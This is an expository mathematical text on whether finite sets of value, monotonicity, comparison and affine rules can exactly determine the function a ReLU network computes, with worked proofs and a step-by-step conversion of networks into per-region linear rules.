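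Finitely many oblique rules can describe the labels of any ReLU classifier. Within one activation region, every score is a linear function of x, so "class 1 outscores class 2" is a single linear inequality. Adding such inequalities to those that define the region gives the part of the region where a given class wins. Since there are finitely many regions, one premise can join all of a class's parts with "or", so one rule per class is enough, apart from ties. Ties need their own rules because they can fill a whole region. For example, the scores (ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2)) are both 0 wherever both inputs are negative.

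Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use this fact to explain single decisions. For a given input, they write down the inequalities that define its activation region and add those that make the winning class score higher than each of the others. They then solve a series of linear programs to delete every inequality that the rest imply. The remaining inequalities form the premise of an oblique rule that holds exactly wherever they are satisfied. Softmax doesn't change the rule, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Across the whole input space, the set where two classes tie typically consists of many linear pieces, which *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes as glued together where activation regions meet.

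Single-variable thresholds cannot do the same, even for the network (x1, x2). A finite set of propositional rules contains finitely many thresholds, which cut the plane into rectangular cells, some unbounded. Every premise has a fixed truth value inside each cell. If t is not a threshold for either variable, the point (t, t), where the two outputs tie, lies inside some cell. That cell also contains points just below the diagonal, with label 1, and points just above it, with label 2. Any true rule that applies in this cell must therefore permit both labels and a tie.

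We get a second classifier that obeys the rules by shifting the points in a small square around (t, t), inside the cell, towards larger x1, as in the earlier proof. Some points just above the diagonal cross it and change from class 2 to class 1, so the rules do not determine the labels under either reading of "exhaustive".

A finite set of value rules can nearly determine the label on a bounded area. Suppose both inputs run from 0 to 1 and we cut each range into 100 equal slices. The rules can then fix the label everywhere except in the 100 cells along the diagonal, which make up 1% of the square. With 200 slices, the undecided share falls to 0.5%. On the whole plane the approximation is much worse, because the rules leave the entire quadrant x1 > M, x2 > M undecided, where M is the largest threshold.

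Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, describe the same limitation in decision trees: a tree that tests one variable at a time has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. They also explain why slanted tests take a lot of computation to find. For n examples with d variables, there are at most n·d single-variable splits, but as many as 2^d times the number of ways to choose d examples out of n when slanted splits are allowed. With 100 examples and ten variables, these limits are 1,000 and about 1.8 × 10^16. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that single-variable tests are also easier to read. There are thus good reasons to extract single-variable rules, even though they cannot express most class boundaries exactly.

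### Finitely many inputs

If a network can receive only finitely many inputs, a table of value rules with one row per input describes it completely. Continuity doesn't restrict the outputs, because the inputs are isolated points. Wurm notes that for every finite list of rational inputs and outputs, there is a ReLU network that fits it, provided that no input appears twice. The two readings of "exhaustive" therefore agree on a finite set of rational inputs. If a consistent rule set permits two rational outputs at some input, there is a network for each of them.

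The clearest case is a Boolean network, in which every input and every unit is either 0 or 1. With n inputs, a table of every possible input combination has 2^n rows, or 1,024 for ten inputs. For images, the table would be too large to list. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are 256^784 possible pictures, a number with 1,889 digits.

When the set of possible inputs is small, researchers can check agreement on every input. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, asked the language model GPT-6-Astra to write the weights of small networks without training them. In one task, the model received a ReLU network whose inputs were strings of 6, 8 or 10 bits, along with a list of 3, 5 or 8 rules. Each rule specified the output for strings in which certain bits had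 certain values. If several rules matched, the first on the list took priority, and if none did, the new network had to reproduce the old one's output. The graders ran the new networks on every possible string, and all 15 scored networks passed with zero error.

The model's construction makes a ReLU network follow a rule list exactly. For a rule that applies when bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 0, it adds the unit ReLU(x1 − x3), which outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for the other three. If m1, m2 and m3 are the outputs of three such units, then ReLU(m3 − m1 − m2) is 1 only if the third rule matches and neither earlier rule does. When any rule matches, a large negative weight pushes the old network's units below zero, which removes their contribution to the output.

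The rule list alone would not have determined the network, because it gives no output for strings that match no rule. The list and the old network's outputs together determine it, but only on bit strings. At x1 = 0.5 and x3 = 0, the detector above outputs 0.5, which corresponds to no rule. Even with a single input, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1) agree at x = 0 and x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.

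A finite domain may also have a description far shorter than its table. In another task, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had the model build recurrent networks that imitate a state machine, a device that reads one bit at a time and moves between states. The largest machine had 14 states and read 16-bit words. Its 28 transitions and its list of accepting states determine the answer for all 65,536 words. This is a different kind of description, though, because it specifies how to process an input step by step.

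Every network that runs on a computer has, in a sense, a finite domain, because the computer stores numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit number has 2^32 possible bit patterns, so a network with one such input needs a table of at most 4.3 billion rows, and a network with two needs at most about 1.8 × 10^19. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, so it does not strictly apply to these networks.

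Rounding can also make the same weights give different outputs, depending on the order in which the machine adds. The standard 32-bit floating-point format stores every whole number exactly only up to 2^24. If a machine adds 1 to 2^24 and then subtracts 2^24, the 1 is lost in rounding and the result is 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1. A table made on one machine may therefore be wrong on another.

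Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, give a condition that rules this out. They express all the numbers in a layer as whole multiples of a small number. If the absolute values of the terms summed by each hidden unit never total more than 2^24 times that number, every partial sum is exact in every order (apart from extremes of scale, which they bound separately). If all layers meet the condition, running the network on every input in a finite domain proves what it computes there. They certified 12 of 15 networks that a language model had written. For an arithmetic unit on pairs of 8-bit numbers, they ran all 327,680 inputs in 4.5 seconds. A network that checks card numbers has 10^16 possible inputs, too many to run, so they tracked the 145 internal states that can occur. The certificates cover only inputs in the domain. For example, their day-of-week network still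 outputs a weekday, without any warning, when its input is not a real date.

With finite precision, a finite set of value rules can determine a network, but it may need billions of inequalities. Suppose a network with one output sometimes outputs v, and let v⁺ be the next larger number that the machine can store. If v and v⁺ satisfied exactly the same inequalities in the rules' conclusions, the rules would permit v⁺ wherever they permit v, so some inequality must separate the two. But an inequality such as "N(x) ≤ 5" separates only one pair of neighbouring numbers. The rules for a network with V different outputs therefore need at least V − 1 inequalities in their conclusions, whatever the premises are. In 32-bit arithmetic, ReLU(x) has about 2.1 billion different outputs, so value rules need about that many inequalities, while the single affine rule "if x ≥ 0, then N(x) = x" covers every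 output.

### A known number of hidden units

The theorem lets the rival network be as large as necessary. Suppose instead that we know the network has one input and a single hidden unit, so that N(x) = a·ReLU(w·x + b) + c. Now four rules, each about a single input, single out ReLU(x):

N(−2) = 0, N(−1) = 0, N(1) = 1, N(2) = 2.

The graph of such a network is either a flat line, which these rules exclude, or a flat half-line that meets a sloping half-line at a kink. The flat part must be on the left. If it were on the right, the kink would lie to the right of 1, because N(1) and N(2) differ. Then −2 and −1 would both be on the sloping part and have different outputs, but the rules make both outputs 0.

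So the flat part is on the left. Because −2 and −1 have equal outputs, they cannot both be on the sloping part, so −2 is on the flat part and the flat part has height 0. The inputs 1 and 2 have nonzero outputs, so they are on the sloping part, which must follow the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2). On that line, the output equals the input, so the line reaches height 0 at x = 0. The kink is therefore at x = 0, and N(x) = ReLU(x).

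The rule N(−2) = 0 shortens the argument but isn't necessary. Without it, if the flat part were on the right, the slope between −1 and 1 would be ½ and the output at 2 could not exceed 1.5, but the rules give 2. If the flat part is on the left, −1 must lie on it, because the points (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are not on one line. Three data points therefore determine the function at every real input, which no finite table could do for a network of unknown size.

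These rules determine the function but not the weights, because no rule about inputs and outputs can distinguish two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x) and ½·ReLU(2x) are equal, and each has one hidden unit, but their weights differ. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) study such networks in general in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*. In one of their examples, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) both clip the input to the range from 0 to 1, even though they have different numbers of layers.

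No finite set of value rules in Wurm's three languages determines ReLU(x) once a second hidden unit is allowed. Given any such set that is true of ReLU(x), let M be a positive number larger than every threshold in the premises. No premise changes its truth value for inputs above M. Any rule that applies there must allow every output above M, since ReLU(x) produces all of them. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − M) has two hidden units and equals ReLU(x) up to M. Above M it outputs 2x − M, which is also greater than M, so it satisfies every rule but computes a different function.

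This rival depends on inputs that may be absurdly large. If we care only about inputs from −2 to 2, four rules do fix ReLU(x) on that range among networks with at most two hidden units in one layer:

- if x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0
- if x > 0, then N(x) > 0
- N(1) = 1
- N(2) = 2

The graph has at most two kinks. One must be at 0, where the output stops being 0, so there is at most one other, at some k between 0 and 2. If k is at most 1, the piece to its right passes through (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the output equals the input there, and the piece to its left joins (0, 0) to (k, k). If k is greater than 1, the piece to its left passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the piece to its right joins (k, k) to (2, 2). In both cases the two pieces lie on the same straight line, so there is no kink at k.

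With three hidden units, no finite set of value rules succeeds even on a bounded range. The earlier rival to ReLU(x) has three units and bends at 0, 0.5 and 1. Shrinking it by a factor s gives

1.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − s/2) + 0.5·ReLU(x − s),

which differs from ReLU(x) only between 0 and s. The premises have finitely many thresholds, so for small enough s there are none strictly between 0 and s. No premise changes its truth value there, and the shrunken rival obeys all the rules for the same reason as the original one.

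Knowing the network's size helps because the size limits how its outputs at different inputs can vary relative to one another. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) point out in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that a network may have exponentially more linear regions than parameters, so the formulas in these regions cannot be independent of one another. For example, a network with two hidden units and no biases computes N(x) = W2·D·W1·x, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. When only one unit is active, the matrix W2·D·W1 contains only that unit's contribution. When both are active, it is the sum of the two contributions. Someone who knows the formulas in the two regions with a single active unit can therefore work out the formula in the region where both are active without any data from that region.

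Research on recovering networks from queries relies on the same advantage, because the record of queries and answers is a finite list of value rules chosen to suit the network. According to Zhang and Bölcskei, earlier work established that for a fixed architecture there are functions whose weights are unique up to rescaling and reordering the units, and that sampling methods can recover them. But every architecture also has functions for which this does not hold.

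In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) pursue the more limited, practical goal of building a copy whose outputs are close to the original network's on most inputs. They assume a known architecture, free choice of inputs and access to the raw output scores in 64-bit precision. For networks with eight hidden layers of eight units, they report relative errors of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. This is strong evidence that a modest list of data points is enough to learn a lot about a network of known size, but it does not determine the function exactly.

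### Sets that no finite list of inequalities describes

If premises and conclusions may both be arbitrary sets, two value rules can be enough for a non-constant function. The function is the identity, N(x) = x, and the rules are

- if x is in A, then N(x) is in A
- if x is not in A, then N(x) is not in A

for a suitable set A of real numbers. The identity obeys both rules whatever A is. We need a set A for which every other ReLU network with one input, one output and rational weights breaks one of them.

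Finitely many rational numbers specify such a network, so there are only countably many, and we can list those that do not compute the identity as N1, N2, N3, and so on. At each step, we permanently decide whether one or two numbers belong to A. When we reach a network Ni, we have decided only finitely many numbers. Since Ni is continuous and is not the identity, Ni(x) differs from x on a whole interval, so we can choose an undecided x from that interval. If Ni(x) is already decided, we put x outside A when Ni(x) is in A, and in A when Ni(x) is outside. If Ni(x) is undecided, we put x in A and Ni(x) outside. Exactly one of the two numbers is then in A, so Ni breaks a rule at x. Any number we never decide on this way stays outside A.

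The first few steps might go as follows. To exclude the constant function 0, we choose x = 1, put 1 in A and leave 0 out. To exclude x + 1, we choose x = 2, put 2 in A and leave 3 out. To exclude the constant function 1, we choose x = 4. Since 1 is already in A, we leave 4 out.

The countable list keeps the construction simple, but with the axiom of choice, a transfinite version of the same procedure also excludes all other networks with real weights.

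These rules determine the network uniquely, even though they don't fix its output at each input separately. At an input in A, they allow any output in A, and the network must be the identity only because no other network satisfies the rules at all inputs at once. The earlier rival networks fail here because every interval, however short, contains numbers in A and numbers outside it. If an interval lay entirely inside or entirely outside A, we could shift the inputs within it without breaking either rule.

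The pair of rules is worthless as an explanation of the network. Someone using them to find the output at 5 learns only that it is in A if and only if 5 is, which leaves infinitely many candidates. Narrowing these down to one requires ruling out every other network, and all the information needed for that is in A, which we built by going through those networks one at a time. The rules look short only because the letter A stands for an infinite list of decisions. The affine rule "N(x) = x" gives the same function without any list.

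## Rules that compare two inputs

The identity can also be singled out without any complicated set, by two short rules:

- for all x and x′, N(x) − N(x′) = x − x′
- N(0) = 0

Setting x′ = 0 in the first rule gives N(x) = x for every x. The conclusion of that comparison rule includes the inputs, so the rule is close to an affine rule. It means that N(x) is x plus an unknown constant.

A comparison rule can succeed even if its conclusion compares only the outputs. For example, the first rule could be "if x − x′ = 1, then N(x) − N(x′) = 1". The function p(x) = N(x) − x then repeats with period 1. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so p is linear to the right of its last bend. A linear function that repeats is constant, so p is constant there and, because it repeats, has the same value everywhere. That value is 0 because N(0) = 0, so N(x) = x. This argument requires the rules to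 apply on the whole real line. If they apply only to inputs from 0 to 10, x plus a zigzag with ten equal teeth also satisfies both rules.

The comparison rules in Wurm's 2025 paper are weaker. They state which of two outputs is larger, but not by how much.

### Two kinds of monotonicity rule

A total monotonicity rule consists of a matrix A and an output index i. The rule is "if Ax ≤ Ax′, then yi ≤ yi′", where yi and yi′ are the values of output i at the inputs x and x′, and the vectors are compared entry by entry. Each row of A describes a quantity that must not fall from x to x′ for the rule to apply.

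Wurm's plain "monotonicity rule" is about the winning class. If class i has the highest score at x and Ax ≤ Ax′, then class i also has the highest score at x′. For example, the classifier N(x1, x2) = (x1, x2) obeys such a rule for class 1 if the rows of A are (1 0) and (0 −1), because a winning class 1 still wins after x1 rises and x2 falls.

A change in input that raises a class's score can still make that class lose. For example, with one input x and the scores (x, 2x), the score of class 1 increases with x, but class 1 wins at x = −1 and loses at x = 1.

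Wurm introduces these rules to interpret fuzzy rules, which use words such as "big" and "small" without a sharp threshold. An example is "if x1 and x3 are big and x2 is small, then output 2 is big". He takes this to mean that if x1 and x3 do not fall and x2 does not rise from one input to another, then output 2 does not fall. This reading is precise, but it discards any information about which values count as big.

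Other readings keep that information. *Implicative and conjunctive fuzzy rules* (Ughetto, Dubois and Prade, 1999) describes gradual rules, such as "the redder the tomato, the riper it is". One membership function gives each colour a degree of redness from 0 to 1, and another gives each tomato a degree of ripeness. In the strictest version of the rule, the degree of ripeness must be at least the degree of redness.

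Gradual rules can determine a non-constant function. *Fuzzy interpolation and level 2 gradual rules* (Galichet, Dubois and Prade, 2003) obtains exact linear interpolation between reference points from rules of the form "the closer x is to a, the closer y is to b". This works if the membership functions are triangular and their degrees add up to 1 everywhere.

For example, let an input x between 0 and 1 be close to 0 to degree 1 − x and close to 1 to degree x. Let an output y between 0 and 2 be close to 0 to degree 1 − y/2 and close to 2 to degree y/2. The rule "the closer x is to 0, the closer y is to 0" requires 1 − x ≤ 1 − y/2, so y ≤ 2x. The rule "the closer x is to 1, the closer y is to 2" requires x ≤ y/2, so y ≥ 2x. Together, the two rules permit only y = 2x. The range of permitted outputs changes with x, which a value rule does not allow.

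### Inputs that the matrix leaves out

A total monotonicity rule lets the other inputs vary freely unless A contains rows for them. With two inputs, the matrix A = (1 0) compares only x1, so x2 may change in any way. If x and x′ have the same x1, then Ax ≤ Ax′ and Ax′ ≤ Ax both hold, so the output must be the same at both points and therefore depends only on x1.

In this form, the rule "a higher income never lowers the score" would prevent debts from affecting the score in a lender's model. To express the usual meaning, in which all else is equal, the rule also needs the rows (0 1) and (0 −1), which together force x2 to be the same in both inputs.

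The formal monotonicity condition in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) constrains one input and leaves the others free, so it also makes the output depend on that input alone. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) avoids this by setting the change in every other input to zero. Wurm also holds the other inputs fixed in his 2026 paper on security properties, but he describes this as the case of his earlier rules in which A selects a single coordinate. Under the 2025 definition, A also needs the extra rows.

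### Why monotonicity rules never suffice alone

The second part of Wurm's Theorem 4 states that a consistent and exhaustive rule set cannot consist only of monotonicity rules of these two kinds. The proof is that every constant function satisfies all such rules, because if the outputs never change, no score falls and the winning class stays the same. The constants 0 and 1 therefore both satisfy any such set, so the set is always consistent but never determines a unique function.

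Value rules can determine only constant functions, and monotonicity rules cannot determine even those. The monotonicity rule with A = (0 0) comes closest. Its premise always holds, so it forces the output to be constant, but it does not specify which constant.

Wurm leaves open whether adding monotonicity rules to a set of value rules would let it determine a non-constant function. His 2026 paper discusses monotonicity rules again but doesn't take up this question, and no later work appears to answer it. The answer depends on how many inputs and outputs the network has and on what conclusions the value rules may have.

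Monotonicity makes value rules more informative. If N(0.50) = 0.50, N(0.51) = 0.51 and N is non-decreasing, then every input between 0.50 and 0.51 has an output in that same range. The two values alone would allow any output for those inputs.

Monotonicity rules also exclude networks produced by the input shift in Wurm's impossibility proof. The network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) satisfies the total monotonicity rule with A = (1 0). If we shift the inputs in the square where both run from 1 to 2, the new network outputs 1.75 at (1.5, 1.5) but still outputs 1.5 at (1.5, 5), outside the square. Its output now depends on x2, which violates the rule.

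### When a mixture still fails

The output-changing proof extends to mixtures if each conclusion uses only thresholds on single outputs. This covers all propositional rules. When the network has one output, it also covers oblique and M-of-N rules, because a half-space of the number line is a threshold.

Let N be a non-constant ReLU network that obeys a finite mixture of this kind. We choose a non-constant output of N and build for it the function g from the earlier proof, using the thresholds from all the conclusions. This g is strictly increasing, maps every threshold to itself and changes some value v that the chosen output takes. The rival applies g to every output of N.

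All the rules survive:

- **Value rules:** as in the earlier proof, no output crosses a threshold.
- **Total monotonicity rules:** if yi ≤ yi′, then g(yi) ≤ g(yi′), because g is increasing.
- **Rules about the winning class:** g preserves the order of the scores at each input, including ties, so the same class wins.

The last point is the reason for changing all outputs in the same way. If we raised only one score, it could overtake another.

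The rival is a ReLU network and differs from N wherever the chosen output equals v, so the mixture does not determine N. In the running example, we could add "N is non-decreasing" to the three rules for ReLU(x). The rival found earlier also satisfies this rule, because its slopes are 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1, none of which is negative.

The rules also cannot determine a non-constant network with only one input, however many outputs it has and whatever the conclusions are. With one input, Ax ≤ Ax′ can only mean x ≤ x′, x ≥ x′, x = x′ or no condition. The half-distance shift f on an interval is strictly increasing, so it preserves all of these. We can choose an interval on which N has a non-zero slope and which contains no threshold from a premise. The rival N(f(x)) obeys every rule but differs from N at the middle of that interval. A mixture can therefore determine a non-constant network only if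 the network has at least two inputs and two outputs.

### Six rules that determine a non-constant network

Two of each are enough if the conclusions may be oblique. The network N(x1, x2) = (ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2)) obeys these six rules, and no other function computable by a ReLU network does:

1. Output 1 is non-decreasing in x1 alone: the total monotonicity rule with A = (1 0) and i = 1.
2. Output 2 is non-decreasing in x2 alone: the total monotonicity rule with A = (0 1) and i = 2.
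3. If x1 = x2, then y1 = y2.
4. If x2 = 2·x1, then y2 = 2·y1.
5. If x1 = 1, then y1 = 1.
6. If x1 = −1, then y1 = 0.

Rules 3 to 6 are value rules. Even "y2 = 2·y1" describes a fixed set of output pairs, a line through the origin. The network satisfies rule 4 because ReLU(2t) = 2·ReLU(t), and it clearly satisfies the other five rules.

Suppose a ReLU network obeys all six rules. Because the monotonicity rules leave the other input free, output 1 is a function g(x1) of x1 alone, and output 2 is a function h(x2) of x2 alone. At the input (t, t), rule 3 gives g(t) = h(t), so both outputs are the same function g. At (t, 2t), rule 4 gives g(2t) = 2·g(t) for every t. Setting t = 0 gives g(0) = 2·g(0), so g(0) = 0.

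Since g has finitely many linear pieces, it has no bend between 0 and some positive number s. On that stretch g(t) = a·t for some slope a. Any larger t comes down to the stretch if we halve it often enough, say k times. Each halving of the input halves the output, so

g(t) = 2^k·g(t/2^k) = 2^k·a·t/2^k = a·t.

So g has a single slope a on the whole positive side and, by the same argument, a single slope b on the negative side. Rule 5 gives a = 1 and rule 6 gives −b = 0, so g(t) = ReLU(t).

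Neither type of rule determines the network alone. If we drop the monotonicity rules, a rival function can shift the inputs in the square where x1 runs from 3 to 4 and x2 from 1 to 2. It still obeys all four value rules, because none of them applies there, but it outputs (3.75, 1.5) at (3.5, 1.5). If we drop the value rules instead, any constant function satisfies the monotonicity rules that remain.

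Rule 4 excludes the output change used in the previous proof, because an increasing change preserves order and equality between outputs but not necessarily their ratios. For example, if g moves 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves 0 and 1 in place, the other five rules still hold. But the outputs at the input (0.5, 1) become (0.75, 1), which violates rule 4 because the second is no longer twice the first.

The rules work because the network contains two copies of g side by side, so a value rule about one input pair (x1, x2) can compare g at two different numbers. Value rules cannot make this comparison when each output can depend on both inputs.

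Unlike the impossibility proofs, this argument depends on the network having finitely many linear pieces. Continuity is not enough. Let g(t) = 0 for t ≤ 0, and for each integer k, let the graph of g join the points (2^k, 2^k), (1.5·2^k, 1.6·2^k) and (2^(k+1), 2^(k+1)) with straight lines. Then g is continuous and non-decreasing, and g(2t) = 2·g(t). Using g for both outputs satisfies all six rules, but no ReLU network can compute g because it has infinitely many bends near 0.

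The six rules uniquely determine the function but are not pointwise exhaustive. No value rule applies at the input (5, 7), and a monotonicity rule excludes no output at a single input taken alone. The earlier counting argument therefore still shows that no finite mixture of rules can be pointwise exhaustive for a non-constant network. The six rules do provide the uniquely determined function that Wurm's open question requires.

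### Comparison rules as rules about two copies

Wurm turns any comparison rule about two inputs into an ordinary rule by running two copies of N, one on x and one on x′, and treating them as a single network with input (x, x′) and output (N(x), N(x′)). A total monotonicity rule is then an oblique value rule about this larger network: if Ax ≤ Ax′, the i-th output of the first copy is at most that of the second.

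Doubling the network does not make the impossibility theorem apply to comparison rules. The theorem guarantees a rival to the doubled network, but that rival may not consist of two copies of the same network. If it changes only the first copy, for example, it does not give us a rival to N.

In his 2026 paper, Wurm treats three security and fairness properties as conditions on two copies:

- **Non-interference:** if two inputs agree in their public coordinates, the outputs are the same, whatever the secret coordinates are.
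- **Monotonicity:** if one coordinate rises and the others stay fixed, no output falls.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** if a protected attribute changes, for example from t to 1 − t, and everything else stays fixed, the winning class stays the same.

The last two may apply only within a region described by linear inequalities. For non-interference, Wurm gives the copies the same public inputs but separate secret inputs, and asks whether they compute the same function. If there are no public inputs, the property requires N to be constant. For ReLU networks, checking any of the three is as hard in the worst case as checking ordinary value rules.

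The proof for the six rules used the two monotonicity rules only as non-interference rules, to show that output 1 does not depend on x2 and output 2 does not depend on x1. It did not use the direction of change, which would matter under Wurm's convention that output units also apply ReLU. In that case g cannot be negative, and since it is non-decreasing with g(0) = 0, it must be 0 for all negative inputs. Rule 6 is then unnecessary.

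Exact equalities like these are easy to state for a constructed network but rarely hold for a trained one, so a usable rule has to tolerate small differences. Wurm points out that a network will fail exact non-interference if a secret correlates with anything in the training data, though typically by a margin too small to matter.

Global robustness requires that if two inputs differ by at most ε in every coordinate, an output differs by at most δ. The tolerance δ is essential. Boetius and Leue explain that a rule requiring every pair of nearby inputs to have the same class forces the whole input space into one class, because a chain of short steps connects any two inputs.

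Checking such a rule requires keeping track of how the two copies of the network are related. For N(x) = ReLU(x) with inputs from 0 to 10, each copy's output can be anything from 0 to 10. If we bound each output separately, the bounds allow the outputs to differ by 10 even when the inputs differ by only 0.1. But ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) always lies between 0 and a − b, so the outputs actually differ by at most 0.1.

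Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, bound the difference between two copies of the network at each unit. If these bounds are too loose, the researchers split the problem according to which copy has the larger value at a chosen unit. On 817 problems, this method solved more than splitting on whether individual units are on or off. It uses approximations, so it can fail to confirm a rule that is true.

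A single copy of the network is also enough to check monotonicity in one input with the others fixed. A ReLU network is non-decreasing in x1 exactly when its slope in x1 is non-negative in every region where the network is linear. With one hidden layer, these slopes are the x1 entries of W2·D·W1. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the slope is 1 when the hidden unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the network is non-decreasing in x1.

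*Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) extends this check to networks of any depth. The extended check searches the whole input range, without using data, for a slope in the wrong direction that exceeds a chosen tolerance. In unconstrained networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units, almost every unit could be on for some inputs and off for others, leaving very many possible activation patterns to consider.

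## Rules that state a linear formula for each region

The slopes of a ReLU network settle whether it is monotone. If we also write down the constant term in each linear region and state where each formula holds, we have described the network completely. No finite set of value rules determines ReLU(x), but two affine rules do:

- if x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0
- if x ≥ 0, then N(x) = x

The same construction works for every ReLU network N, with one rule per linear region. Each rule's premise is the region, and its conclusion is N's linear formula there. The list is finite because N has finitely many linear regions, and consistent because N satisfies every rule. It is pointwise exhaustive because every input lies in some linear region, and that region's rule permits only the output given by its formula. The premises use the same linear inequalities as Wurm's oblique rules, but the conclusions differ.

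Every affine rule about N is also a value rule about a larger network, M(x) = (x, N(x)), which outputs both its input and N's output. For N(x) = ReLU(x), the second rule above becomes "if x ≥ 0, then the two outputs of M are equal", which places the output pair in a fixed set, the diagonal line. Wurm's theorem therefore guarantees that M has a rival. Shifting the inputs between 0 and 1 as before produces one, which outputs (0.75, 0.75) at x = 0.5. This obeys the rule, but the first output no longer equals the input, so the rival to M does not give us a rival to N.

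A set of true affine rules determines N exactly when every ball of inputs, however small, contains an input that the rules cover, so the rules need not cover every input. If they miss a whole ball, we can add a small tent function inside that ball to N and get a different ReLU network that satisfies the same rules. If they miss no whole ball, continuity fixes the output at every missed input, as it did for the earlier rule about x ≠ 0.

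### Converting a network into affine rules

To find the rules, we follow an unspecified input x through the network and split into cases whenever a unit could be either on or off. For each case, or branch, we record the inequalities that x must satisfy and a linear formula in x for every value computed so far.

1. Start with a single branch that has no inequalities.
2. Take the next hidden unit. Its weighted sum combines values from the previous layer, so within a branch it is a linear formula z(x).
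3. Split the branch in two. In one copy, add the inequality z(x) > 0 and record z(x) as the unit's output. In the other, add z(x) ≤ 0 and record 0.
4. Discard a copy if no input satisfies all its inequalities.
5. After the last hidden unit, apply the weights of the output layer. Each surviving branch is now a leaf, with a list of inequalities and a formula for the output.
6. Merge leaves that have the same formula by joining their premises with "or".

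Step 4 is a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Linear programmes can't include strict inequalities, so we add a variable t ≤ 1 and replace each condition z(x) > 0 with z(x) ≥ t. If the largest possible t is positive, some input satisfies all the original conditions and we keep the branch.

The leaves reproduce N at every input. Each weighted sum is either positive or not, so every input follows exactly one path, and the formulas recorded along that path match what the network computes. In matrix form, each branch stores the product of the weight and activation matrices up to the current layer. Monke and colleagues call this product the effective weight matrix, and each of its rows gives the test for one unit.

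The network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1) shows every step. The tests for the two units in the first layer are x1 > 0 and x2 > 0, which give four branches. The weighted sum at the third unit has a different formula in each:

| Branch | Sum at the third unit | Third unit off | Third unit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −1 | output 0 | impossible |
| x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − 1 | output 0 if x1 ≤ 1 | output x1 − 1 if x1 > 1 |
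| x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0 | x2 − 1 | output 0 if x2 ≤ 1 | output x2 − 1 if x2 > 1 |
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 | output 0 if x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | output x1 + x2 − 1 if x1 + x2 > 1 |

Three units have eight conceivable patterns. The linear programme rules out one of them, because the third unit cannot be on when both others are off: that would require −1 > 0. The other seven patterns occur, and in four of them the output is 0. After merging these four leaves, we have four rules:

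- if x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1, then N(x) = 0
- if x1 > 1 and x2 ≤ 0, then N(x) = x1 − 1
- if x1 ≤ 0 and x2 > 1, then N(x) = x2 − 1
- if x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 1, then N(x) = x1 + x2 − 1

Joining the four zero leaves with "or" gives a longer premise than the first rule's, but both describe the same set of inputs. Every input in one of those leaves satisfies the three inequalities, and every input that satisfies all three falls into one of the leaves, depending on the signs of x1 and x2. All three inequalities are needed. For example, (2, −3) satisfies the second and third but not the first, and the network outputs 1 there.

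We can check the rules without the tree. ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is the largest of 0, x1, x2 and x1 + x2, so N(x) is the largest of 0, x1 − 1, x2 − 1 and x1 + x2 − 1. The premise of each rule above describes where that rule's formula is the largest. This shortcut works because N is convex, which is not true of ReLU networks in general.

Merging regions that share a formula can leave fewer rules than linear regions. The network N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, falls to 0 at x = 2, and stays there. It has four linear regions but needs only three rules, because one rule, "if x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 2, then N(x) = 0", covers both flat parts.

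### Earlier exact conversions

Monke and colleagues credit Chu and co-workers with converting piecewise linear networks into equivalent sets of local linear classifiers in 2018. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass presented EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree), which builds a tree layer by layer from the hidden units of a ReLU classifier and keeps all of the network's performance. They also presented Extended C-Net, which learns a tree from the last hidden layer to the outputs and projects the tree's tests back through the weights. EC-DT had higher fidelity, while Extended C-Net produced the most compact trees.

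In a tree, identical subtrees can appear in many places. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) lets branches rejoin. Its typed affine decision structures are graphs with linear inequalities at the inner nodes and linear formulas at the leaves. Two operations shrink a graph without changing the function it represents. If two nodes lead to the same results for every input, all the edges into one of them can point to the other. If the earlier tests on every path to a node already determine the outcome of its test, the paths can skip that node. In the worked example, the first operation merges the four zero leaves and the second removes the test −1 > 0.

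These graphs have no unique smallest form, so two different graphs may describe the same network. Simpler kinds of decision diagram avoid this by always applying the tests in the same order. Schlüter and colleagues explain that for ReLU networks, a fixed order would typically make the graph's size doubly exponential in the number of units, because the tests in later layers depend on the results of earlier tests.

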